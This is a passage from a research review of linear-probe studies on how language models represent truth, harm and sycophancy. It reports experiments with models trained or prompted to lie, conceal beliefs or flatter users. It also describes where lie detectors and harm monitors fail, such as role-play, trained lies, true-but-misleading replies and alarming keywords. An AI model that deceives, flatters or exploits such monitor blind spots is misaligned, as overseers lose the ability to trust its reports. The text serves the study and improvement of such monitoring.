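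Sycophantic lying is a better test, because the model changes its answer under pressure. The format may explain part of the probes' failure, since they were trained on full statements and tested on replies that chose an option by its letter. The model's beliefs may also be weaker here, since it gave in more often when it had been less confident. To address this, Ying and colleagues kept only confident answers or only correct ones, and got similar results each way.

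The joint probe shows that one flat boundary can work for all these domains, but it doesn't show that the model has one concept of truth. The probe was trained on examples of every domain in the test, so it might miss a new kind of lie. Its direction could also be a sum of separate directions, just as a probe can detect both violence and fraud by adding one feature for each.

Ying and colleagues searched for directions by training a probe on all domains, deleting its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. The first five directions all worked across domains, and the first reached 85% accuracy on logical statements and 100% on a test about concealed insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but were near chance in most others.

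In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the information that linear probes could use for one truth type. Probes for the other types still worked on their own type, but transfer failed for some types and not for others. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and that many apply to a few domains. The prediction of "one direction" is therefore too simple if it means that truth is stored along a single line, but it holds in the weaker sense that a single weighted sum can separate true from false across many topics.

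### When two probes are similar

Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. For two probes with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, it is

*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀ Σ *w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀ Σ *w*₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in their data matter much.

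Suppose activations vary independently along two axes, with a variance of 100 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they look nearly opposite. Their variance-weighted similarity is 0.995, because the axis on which they disagree hardly affects either probe's scores.

The weighted formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This makes the 98% less surprising, since a probe whose scores correlate with those of a nearly perfect probe should also rank the examples well. The finding is mainly useful as a warning against relying on plain cosines. The near-right angles that Armstrong and colleagues found between kinds of correctness do not establish that the kinds are independent. Their failed transfer to TruthfulQA is better evidence of independence.

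### Effects of post-training and steering

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, the text predictors that developers turn into assistants by post-training. Probes trained on the four types of factual claim detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version. In an 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly.

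The comparison weakens the objection about format because base and chat models were given the same kind of question. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this by altering the geometry. Even 0.74 is too low for a reliable monitor.

They tested whether the model uses the directions by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These are changes in the odds of about 5% and 7%, which would rarely change the model's answer.

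The test also favoured the specific directions, most of which came from factual data. The general direction included variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The result is therefore weak evidence that specific directions steer better in general, but it shows that a direction can detect well but control poorly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting deception and controlling it.

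### Telling the truth apart from the expected answer

A probe trained only on cases where a model answers truthfully can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing well, until it lied to the rival in every test.

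A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still linearly readable, even though the first result might have suggested that the model had hidden it from the probe.

The algebra is the same as for "not". With an ally, the secret value and the expected answer are always equal, so we cannot tell from the labels which one a probe has learned. With a rival they are opposites, so the predictions of a probe that follows the expected answer reverse. We would expect this kind of reversal from the matching example when the training data is narrow. The game is an easy case because the prompt states the secret value, and the probe may only detect a copy of it. When the model had to infer the value, no version of the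 model deceived reliably.

Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each prompt can create apparent differences between prompts. Across 14 wordings of the instruction to a Llama model, retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations. A single probe trained on another wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them.

Role-play creates a similar ambiguity, because a model can play a character whose beliefs contradict its usual answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. By the human standard, playing a flat-earther isn't necessarily lying, so their benchmark mainly tests whether probes track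 the model's default beliefs or the character's.

They compared eight earlier probes with a new one. In the "own prompt" test, each true answer followed an ordinary prompt and each false one followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the "shared prompt" test, both answers followed the character's prompt. A third test separated truth from obedience: the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer did so. These are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama-3.3-70B:

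| What the probe learned from | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
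| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the last column mean that the earlier probes scored obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient correct ones. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on ordinary and negated statements, plus questions where the prompt called for a wrong answer and the model either gave one or answered correctly. Its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they designed this training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained none of the 15 characters.

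This is good evidence for the prediction that a linear probe can succeed if its training data cover all the combinations, but it does not rule out other confusions. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

### How well lie detectors work

Some probes are meant to detect the intention to deceive rather than the truth of a statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, then give it the same factual statement in both cases. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would make the sentence true or false.

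*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The standard version had an average AUROC of 0.689, but scored 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. The wording of the two instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of 23 wordings for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, which inflates the figure.

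Probes trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Linear probes can therefore detect each kind of deception, but a direction learned from one kind may not detect another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching probes to the kind of deception that most worries a developer.

It also matters whether a model lies because of its prompt or its training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, first tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and found that detection generally worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for these beliefs, because a model trained to say something false might come to believe it, and would then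 not be lying.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared (50% is guessing):

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

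The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so a badly placed cut-off caused part of its drop in performance. Training does not explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to make models hide the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 85%, but the other two detectors were still near chance. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82% on trained lies. The comparison favoured this language model because the researchers had kept only lies visible in the reasoning.

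### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The matching account predicts that a probe may detect only what a model says, or only what it believes. *The Geometry of Lies*, by Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), tests this with a set of lies in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. On Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials. A rule that flags every denial, without using activations, has an AUROC of 0.916, so a probe that scores high on this set may be detecting only the wording.

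To remove that cue, they compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions estimated from the difference between deceptive and honest characters. The three main directions of this kind did no better than random ones on the Llama and Qwen models, and one clearly beat random directions only on Mistral.

A "knowledge direction" worked better. This was the difference in means between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the lies from the honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The direction detects whether the model can answer the question, not whether the reply misrepresents that. If the reply had been "I know the answer", a high score would have indicated honesty.

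These detectors also miss many lies when false alarms must be rare. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors with the cut-off set to flag 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Whether deception is a smaller region

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Think Before You Lie* that honesty and deception are regions of different sizes in a model's activation space. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as missing a raise by crediting a colleague, and asked them to choose between an honest and a deceptive option. The models usually chose honesty. When the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled another response or added random noise to the activations, deceptive choices switched to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

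A small region of deception surrounded by honesty would produce this pattern, and no single direction could separate the two. But a flat boundary would also produce it if deceptive choices were usually closer to the boundary. For example, if the boundary is at 0, honest choices score about 4 and deceptive ones about −1, noise that shifts scores by 2 will flip many deceptive choices and few honest ones. The experiments therefore do not favour a convex region over a half-space. They also measured which action a model recommends, which is not the same as whether the model is lying.

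### Falsehood without deception, and deception without falsehood

The prediction for lying would be wrong if a good probe scored honest mistakes as high as lies. The benchmarks of von Klinski and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues cannot fully test this, because they keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing encourages it to lie. This ensures that false answers don't come from a lack of knowledge, but it also removes honest mistakes.

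*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, comes closer by testing probes on false statements made without deceptive intent. The model was sarcastic, played a game in which only wrong answers counted, or translated someone else's deceptive line. Probes like those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed often flagged these harmless replies as deceptive. This is a serious problem for a monitor, but it is not quite the predicted failure, since the model presumably knows that the statements are false. English speakers also tended to count knowingly false statements as lies even without an intent to deceive.

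Conversely, a model can deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead in this way. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog also notes that lie detectors score only assertions, while a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. A probe for false statements would not detect the true but misleading reply that Ann has been ill.

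## Harm

A request for help with a burglary and a request for a racist joke share few words, but a language model may represent both as harmful. It could use one direction for every kind of harm, a separate direction for each kind, or a shared direction plus others for particular kinds. The human data suggest the third arrangement.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of that kind and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

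The probes had an average test accuracy of 0.90, but each test set contained only two prompts, a tenth of the 20 available. If the researchers instead split the data by token, the test set would have included tokens from prompts used to train the probe. They also tested the probes on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems, counting a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 0.65, even though mathematics problems should be easy to recognise as safe. Most of the errors were harmful prompts that the probes missed.

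To find out how much the 55 directions had in common, the researchers computed their effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes for a set of vectors, starting with the axis that captures the most of their total squared length. If σ₁² is the squared length along the first axis, σ₂² along the second, and so on up to σₙ², the effective rank at a threshold τ is the smallest *m* for which

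(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single axis captured at least 95% of the squared length of all 55 directions (an effective rank of 1 at τ = 0.95).

A model can distinguish kinds of harm even when the effective rank is 1. Suppose harmless prompts are at (0, 0), violent ones at (1, 0.2) and fraudulent ones at (1, −0.2). The first axis captures 96% of the squared length of the two displacements from harmless to harmful, so their effective rank is 1, but the second coordinate still separates violence from fraud perfectly.

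Shah and colleagues also deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only to about 0.87, which they interpret as a sign that the representation of each kind of harm is more complicated than one direction. But a poorly estimated direction would give the same result. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, deleting it leaves 71% of the distance between harmful and harmless prompts intact, so a new probe could succeed even if harm had only one direction. The new directions were also very similar to one another, with a single axis capturing at least 84% of their squared length. We would expect this if all the original probes had missed the same part of one direction.

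### Effects of a shared baseline

All 55 probes used the same safe baseline, which makes their directions look alike even when the concepts have nothing in common. If each "kind of harm" were just ten more prompts drawn at random from the same source as the ten safe ones, each direction would be the average of one random set minus the average of the safe set. Both averages would contain about the same amount of random error, and all 55 directions would share the error in the safe average, so any two directions would have a cosine of about 0.5.

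*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this effect in the small language model OLMo-2 1B. Probes for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 when they all used the same 40 neutral sentences. The average fell to 0.013 when each example had its own neutral counterpart.

The same paper gives a formula that connects these cosines to effective rank. For *k* directions of equal length with an average cosine of *c*, the first axis captures a share of

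(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*

For 55 directions with an average cosine of 0.53, this share is 54%. It reaches 95% only when the average cosine is about 0.95. Small samples and a shared baseline would therefore inflate the similarity between the 55 directions, but random error alone would not make them nearly identical.

A systematic difference between the harmful and safe prompts could. Let *B* be the distance between the average safe prompt and the average harmful prompt, and let each kind of harm lie a distance *D* from the average harmful prompt, in a direction of its own. The cosine between the directions for any two kinds is then

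*B*² / (*B*² + *D*²)

This reaches 0.95 when *B* is about 4.4 times *D*. Harm might create such a gap, but so might any other difference between questions written for a safety benchmark and everyday instructions, such as phrasing. The drop to 0.65 on new data suggests that the shared direction depends at least partly on these other differences.

The small differences between the 55 directions seem to carry almost no information about the kinds of harm. When Shah and colleagues clustered the directions, the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. They also looked for the words that scored highest on some of the probes, and the top ten for "weapon" and "data theft" shared nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

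*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) avoided the baseline problem by leaving out safe prompts. It fitted linear probes to tell ten categories of harm apart, using 10,583 harmful prompts. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.937 on new prompts, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. A model's activations therefore contain directions that distinguish kinds of harm. However, the AUROC was already 0.903 at the first block of the network, so much of this information probably comes from vocabulary. Prompts about hacking and prompts about harassment use different words, so a probe could separate them even if the model did not represent them as different kinds of harm.

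### Moral foundations in language models

Two studies looked for the categories of moral foundations theory, in which harm to people falls under "care". Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity), using 32 pairs of sentences for each. Every pair matched a sentence about a moral violation or virtue with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic.

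In the layers where the directions were stable, their average cosine was between 0.23 and 0.27, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts matched in the same way. The 55 harm directions, by contrast, were nearly identical to each other. A larger model from the same family gave similar values for the six directions. They therefore share a component, but each also has a large separate part. The shared component may not be specifically moral, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional sentences without moral content.

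Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five of the foundations (all but liberty) in 14 models with seven billion to 70 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and about 200 that broke a social convention without being immoral. They computed each foundation's direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on that foundation's scenarios and on the contrasting ones. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

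All five directions separated their posts from non-moral posts in all seven base models, so this structure does not depend on post-training. But the separation was weak. Even at the best layer, the median AUROC across base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Steering gave stronger results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction raised the model's ratings for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered them, roughly in proportion to steering strength.

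Neither study found the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, with care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other:

| Relationship | Moral foundations theory | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and fairness | Same group | Fairness closer to authority than to care in 12 models | No consistent pairing |
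| Loyalty and authority | Same group | Very close in all models | Close at some layers |
| Sanctity | With loyalty and authority | Far from the rest in 12 models | Most often paired with care |

The evidence against the theory's grouping is weaker in the OLMo models. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would have a one in ten chance of occurring at random.

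Sanctity was isolated in most of the 14 models, which fits the human data better than the theory does. In Landy and Bartels's experiment, purity also fell outside the main cluster of moral violations. But people grouped care with fairness, loyalty and authority, while in the models care tended to be separate. The two model studies also disagree about sanctity, perhaps because they measured different things. Reblitz-Richardson compared the angles between directions, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how well a direction estimated from short scenarios separated Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority could seem close on that measure because the direction separating them did not work on Reddit posts.

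Yu and colleagues conclude that separate directions support the theory of several moral foundations over the theory that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm. This doesn't follow, because a model needs to distinguish betrayal from disobedience to predict text about them, even if people condemn both because they perceive a victim. It would count against the harm-based theory if the foundations had nothing in common, but they share a component in the OLMo models.

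### Flat and curved boundaries

Even if harm has several directions, a developer may be able to detect it with a few flat boundaries. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) compared flat and curved boundaries on BeaverTails, a dataset labelled with 14 categories of harm. The study used activations from the last layer of Qwen3.5-9B, converted into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder.

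Their flat method surrounds the safe examples with a polytope and flags anything that falls outside at least one of its sides. The main curved method draws cones around the harmful examples. If a cone has its tip at *a*, an axis *v* of length 1 and an opening angle α, it contains the point *z* when

(*z* − *a*) · *v* > ‖*z* − *a*‖ cos α

At an angle of 90 degrees, the right-hand side is zero and the cone becomes a half-space, so training can flatten a cone if curvature does not help.

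When all the harm categories were combined and each method used 36 boundaries, flat boundaries classified 94.0% of 29,414 test examples correctly, cylinders 95.0% and cones 95.6%. The cones' advantage of 1.6 percentage points over the flat boundaries may have little to do with curvature. The researchers attribute the flat boundaries' lower accuracy to their unequal scales, which the other two methods corrected. Nine of the 36 cones had also flattened into half-spaces, and 27 of the 36 cylinders had shrunk to a radius of zero, leaving only flat limits at their ends.

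The cones' advantage over flat boundaries almost disappeared when the researchers trained a separate classifier for each category. When both started from directions found by the autoencoder, average accuracy was 97.0% for cones and 96.9% for flat boundaries across the 12 categories with results for both.

Two flat boundaries were enough for 12 of the 14 categories, which Uehara and colleagues see as suggestive evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. But they chose the number of boundaries with a clustering score that is undefined for a single cluster, so two was effectively the minimum, and one might have been enough. The autoencoder also sets negative values to zero, so a boundary that is flat in its features can be bent in the original activations. The results show that harm is easy to separate in the autoencoder's features, at least on examples from the same dataset, but not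 that it is a half-space in the original activations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares a single linear probe, which draws one flat boundary, with curved probes and groups of probes. Researchers trained models to avoid harmful completions, using one of these types of probe to detect them. The single linear probe led to about the same trade-off between harmfulness and usefulness as the others. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes a classifier that adds products of activation values when a case needs more scrutiny, and describes the ordinary linear probe as a "cheap yet capable baseline".

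A claim that harm is linearly separable can also rest on a classifier that is not a simple linear probe. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained classifiers on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and concludes that the model stores safety information in linearly separable form. The classifiers scored 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But they have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one activation in this model has 4,097. The scores therefore show that the final layer contains safety information, but they don't show that one direction is enough to read it.

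### Harmful requests and alarming words

A harm probe may respond to words such as "kill" and "weapon" instead of to what the user is asking for. One of Shah and colleagues' probes scored the word "weapons" 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this problem with XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. One safe prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and tested them only on types of prompt they had not seen, such as figurative language. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they detected something beyond individual words.

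Their lead varied more on 2,474 prompts from other sources, from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in one benchmark, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. Tsatsos cites an earlier study in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, and simple word counts did equally well.

### Harm and refusal

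Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe trained on typical examples could detect either the harm or the coming refusal. Similarly, a truth probe trained on a narrow dataset could detect the expected answer rather than truth.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmless requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for these requests tended to cluster by harmfulness, so a harmful request resembled other harmful requests even if the model answered it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request, they tended to cluster by whether the model would refuse.

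The researchers then steered the models along each direction. Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions represented different things. The researchers therefore added a question after each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

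This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, because the same steering would otherwise have changed both the refusals and the answers about harm. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

The 55 harm directions may also be nearly identical because the probes partly detected refusal, which is much the same whether the request concerns weapons or tax fraud. In a separate test by Shah and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 89% of harmful prompts, so harm and refusal probably coincided in most of their training data too.

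Their steering results leave it unclear what the shared direction represents. Subtracting it raised the share of safe responses from 89% to as much as 100% and slightly lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. Zhao and colleagues got more refusals by adding their harmfulness direction, so the two vectors seem to have opposite effects. The vectors may differ only in sign, because singular value decomposition finds an axis but does not determine which end means "harmful". The shared-direction study also does not compare its results with steering along a random direction.

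A 2024 study described refusal as depending on a single direction, but by 2025 other researchers had found that it spans several dimensions. *AlignTree* (2025) cites such work as evidence that refusal may be non-linear, and combines the single direction with non-linear classifiers to detect harmful requests. The 2024 finding still shows that one direction can have a large effect on behaviour, but it does not show that this direction contains everything the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

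### Transfer between kinds of harm

Research on human concepts predicts that a probe trained on one kind of harm will partly detect the others. None of these studies tests this directly, so the evidence is indirect.

The finding of 55 nearly identical directions is hard to rely on because of the shared baseline, the tiny samples and the overlap with refusal. If it holds, it contradicts the prediction, since a probe for weapons would detect employment scams almost as well as a probe trained on scams. The ten-category experiment shows that models also have information that distinguishes kinds of harm, although vocabulary may account for much of it.

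The moral foundations fit the prediction better, because each foundation's probe had its own matched neutral sentences. A cosine of 0.26 between two directions would lead to partial transfer. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions, and a probe separates its own category from neutral sentences by four standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.998. If another category lies equally far from neutral and its direction has a cosine of 0.26 with the first, the probe separates it by only about one standard deviation, for an AUROC of 0.77. This is a rough estimate, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The foundations are also broader than kinds of harm, and violence and fraud may have more in common than care and loyalty do.

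A direct test would train a probe on one kind of harm and measure its AUROC on each of the others, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. It should include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that predicts refusal. To test whether models share the human template of an agent harming a victim, the examples would also have to vary who does what to whom. Benchmarks that label whole requests as safe or unsafe do not isolate the effect of these roles.

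## Sycophancy

In everyday speech, a sycophant flatters and agrees with people to win their favour. The word is used more broadly for language models. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) mentions agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds endorsing what users did in personal conflicts and supporting their political views. People do not see every form as bad. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures three facets of how sycophantic a model seems and links one, excitement, to positive impressions. A probe for "sycophancy" may therefore detect different things depending on which examples its developers chose.

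### Agreement and praise as separate behaviours

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether models represent agreement and praise along the same direction. They also distinguished agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones:

| The user's claim | The model's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
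| 18 − 12 = 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

One of their nine datasets contains arithmetic problems like these. The others contain factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The researchers built the replies from templates so they could vary agreement, the truth of the claim and praise independently. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assigned the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative. Without this filter, some of the agreement counted as sycophantic would have been the model making the same mistake as the user.

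To study sycophantic praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues added remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some replies and neutral ones such as "That's a passable question" to others. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was clearly excessive. But they counted all praise as sycophantic, so their direction may detect praise of any kind. In a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), the group argues that whether praise is excessive depends on the quality of the user's work and the user's expected ability. To recognize excessive praise, a model would have to compare the praise with both, and the 2025 datasets do not test whether models do this.

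### How the directions separate

At each layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference between the mean activation at the end of the reply for examples of that behaviour and the mean for all other examples. In the chat model Qwen3-30B, praise was linearly separable by layer 8. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement separated their examples only moderately in layers 5 to 15, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the AUROC exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30.

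In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier mistook 5,072 of 10,000 genuine agreements for sycophantic ones, but only 14 for disagreements. In the late layers, it mistook 579 for sycophantic agreements. The early errors are what we would expect if the early directions detect agreement of any kind.

The angles between the directions support the same conclusion. The researchers combined the directions from all nine datasets and compared the main axis for each behaviour. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly realigned. The axis for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

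A simple calculation suggests what happens between the early and middle layers. Suppose a layer stores agreement along one axis, at *A* for agreement and −*A* for disagreement, and the truth of the user's claim along a perpendicular axis, at *T* for true and −*T* for false. Sycophantic agreement is then at (*A*, −*T*) and genuine agreement at (*A*, *T*). If all four combinations are equally common, the difference in means for each behaviour points towards its own position, so the cosine between the two directions is

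(*A*² − *T*²) / (*A*² + *T*²)

This cosine is 0.99 when *T* is about 7% of *A*, and 0.07 when *T* is about 93% of *A*. We would therefore expect the measured cosines if the model represents agreement first and adds whether the claim is true later, until both are about equally strong.

A conjunction of agreement and falsehood requires this order, but a weighted sum of agreement and truth can also rank sycophantic agreement highest. The model may therefore store only agreement and truth, as two separate facts that the probe combines.

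The directions for praise and agreement are at right angles, which is evidence against a large shared feature, such as a wish to please the user. But random directions are also nearly at right angles. The model was also reading scripted replies, and it would almost never have given the sycophantic ones itself, so a feature for pleasing the user may not have been active.

### What steering changed

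To test whether the model uses these directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues added the vectors for sycophantic agreement and praise to the activations, and subtracted the vector for genuine agreement. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
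| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Of the three behaviours, the two kinds of agreement could share a single direction and still show these small side effects. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones, so neither rate had much room to move further in that direction. Adding a vector for agreement in general would therefore mainly raise agreement with false claims, and subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with true ones.

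A harder test, which used 2,451 questions based on TruthfulQA without the filter, avoids most of this problem. Before either vector was added, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic vector raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 percentage points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Adding the genuine vector raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. If the two vectors shared one direction, both would have changed the two rates in the same proportion. This is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be controlled separately, but the effects are small.

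The researchers also tested long conversations in which users kept pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. The two vectors differed much less in their effect on how many times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

### Whether the model computes the combination

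More probing of these datasets cannot show whether the model computes the conjunction. Agreement, the truth of the claim and the truth of the reply are enough to account for all the differences between the average activations of the four combinations of claim and reply. The reply is false only in sycophantic agreement and incorrect disagreement. An apparent feature for sycophantic agreement could therefore be a mixture of these three features.

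Intervention could settle the question. A researcher could change only the truth component in an early layer, from "false" to "true", and check whether the sycophancy direction in a later layer responds when the reply agrees with the user but not when it disagrees. To show that the model uses this direction, the experiment would also need a behaviour that depends on the combination of truth and agreement. For example, the model might retract an answer when asked whether it really believes what it said. Removing the sycophancy direction should make retractions rarer after sycophantic agreement, but not after incorrect disagreement, and adding it back should restore them.

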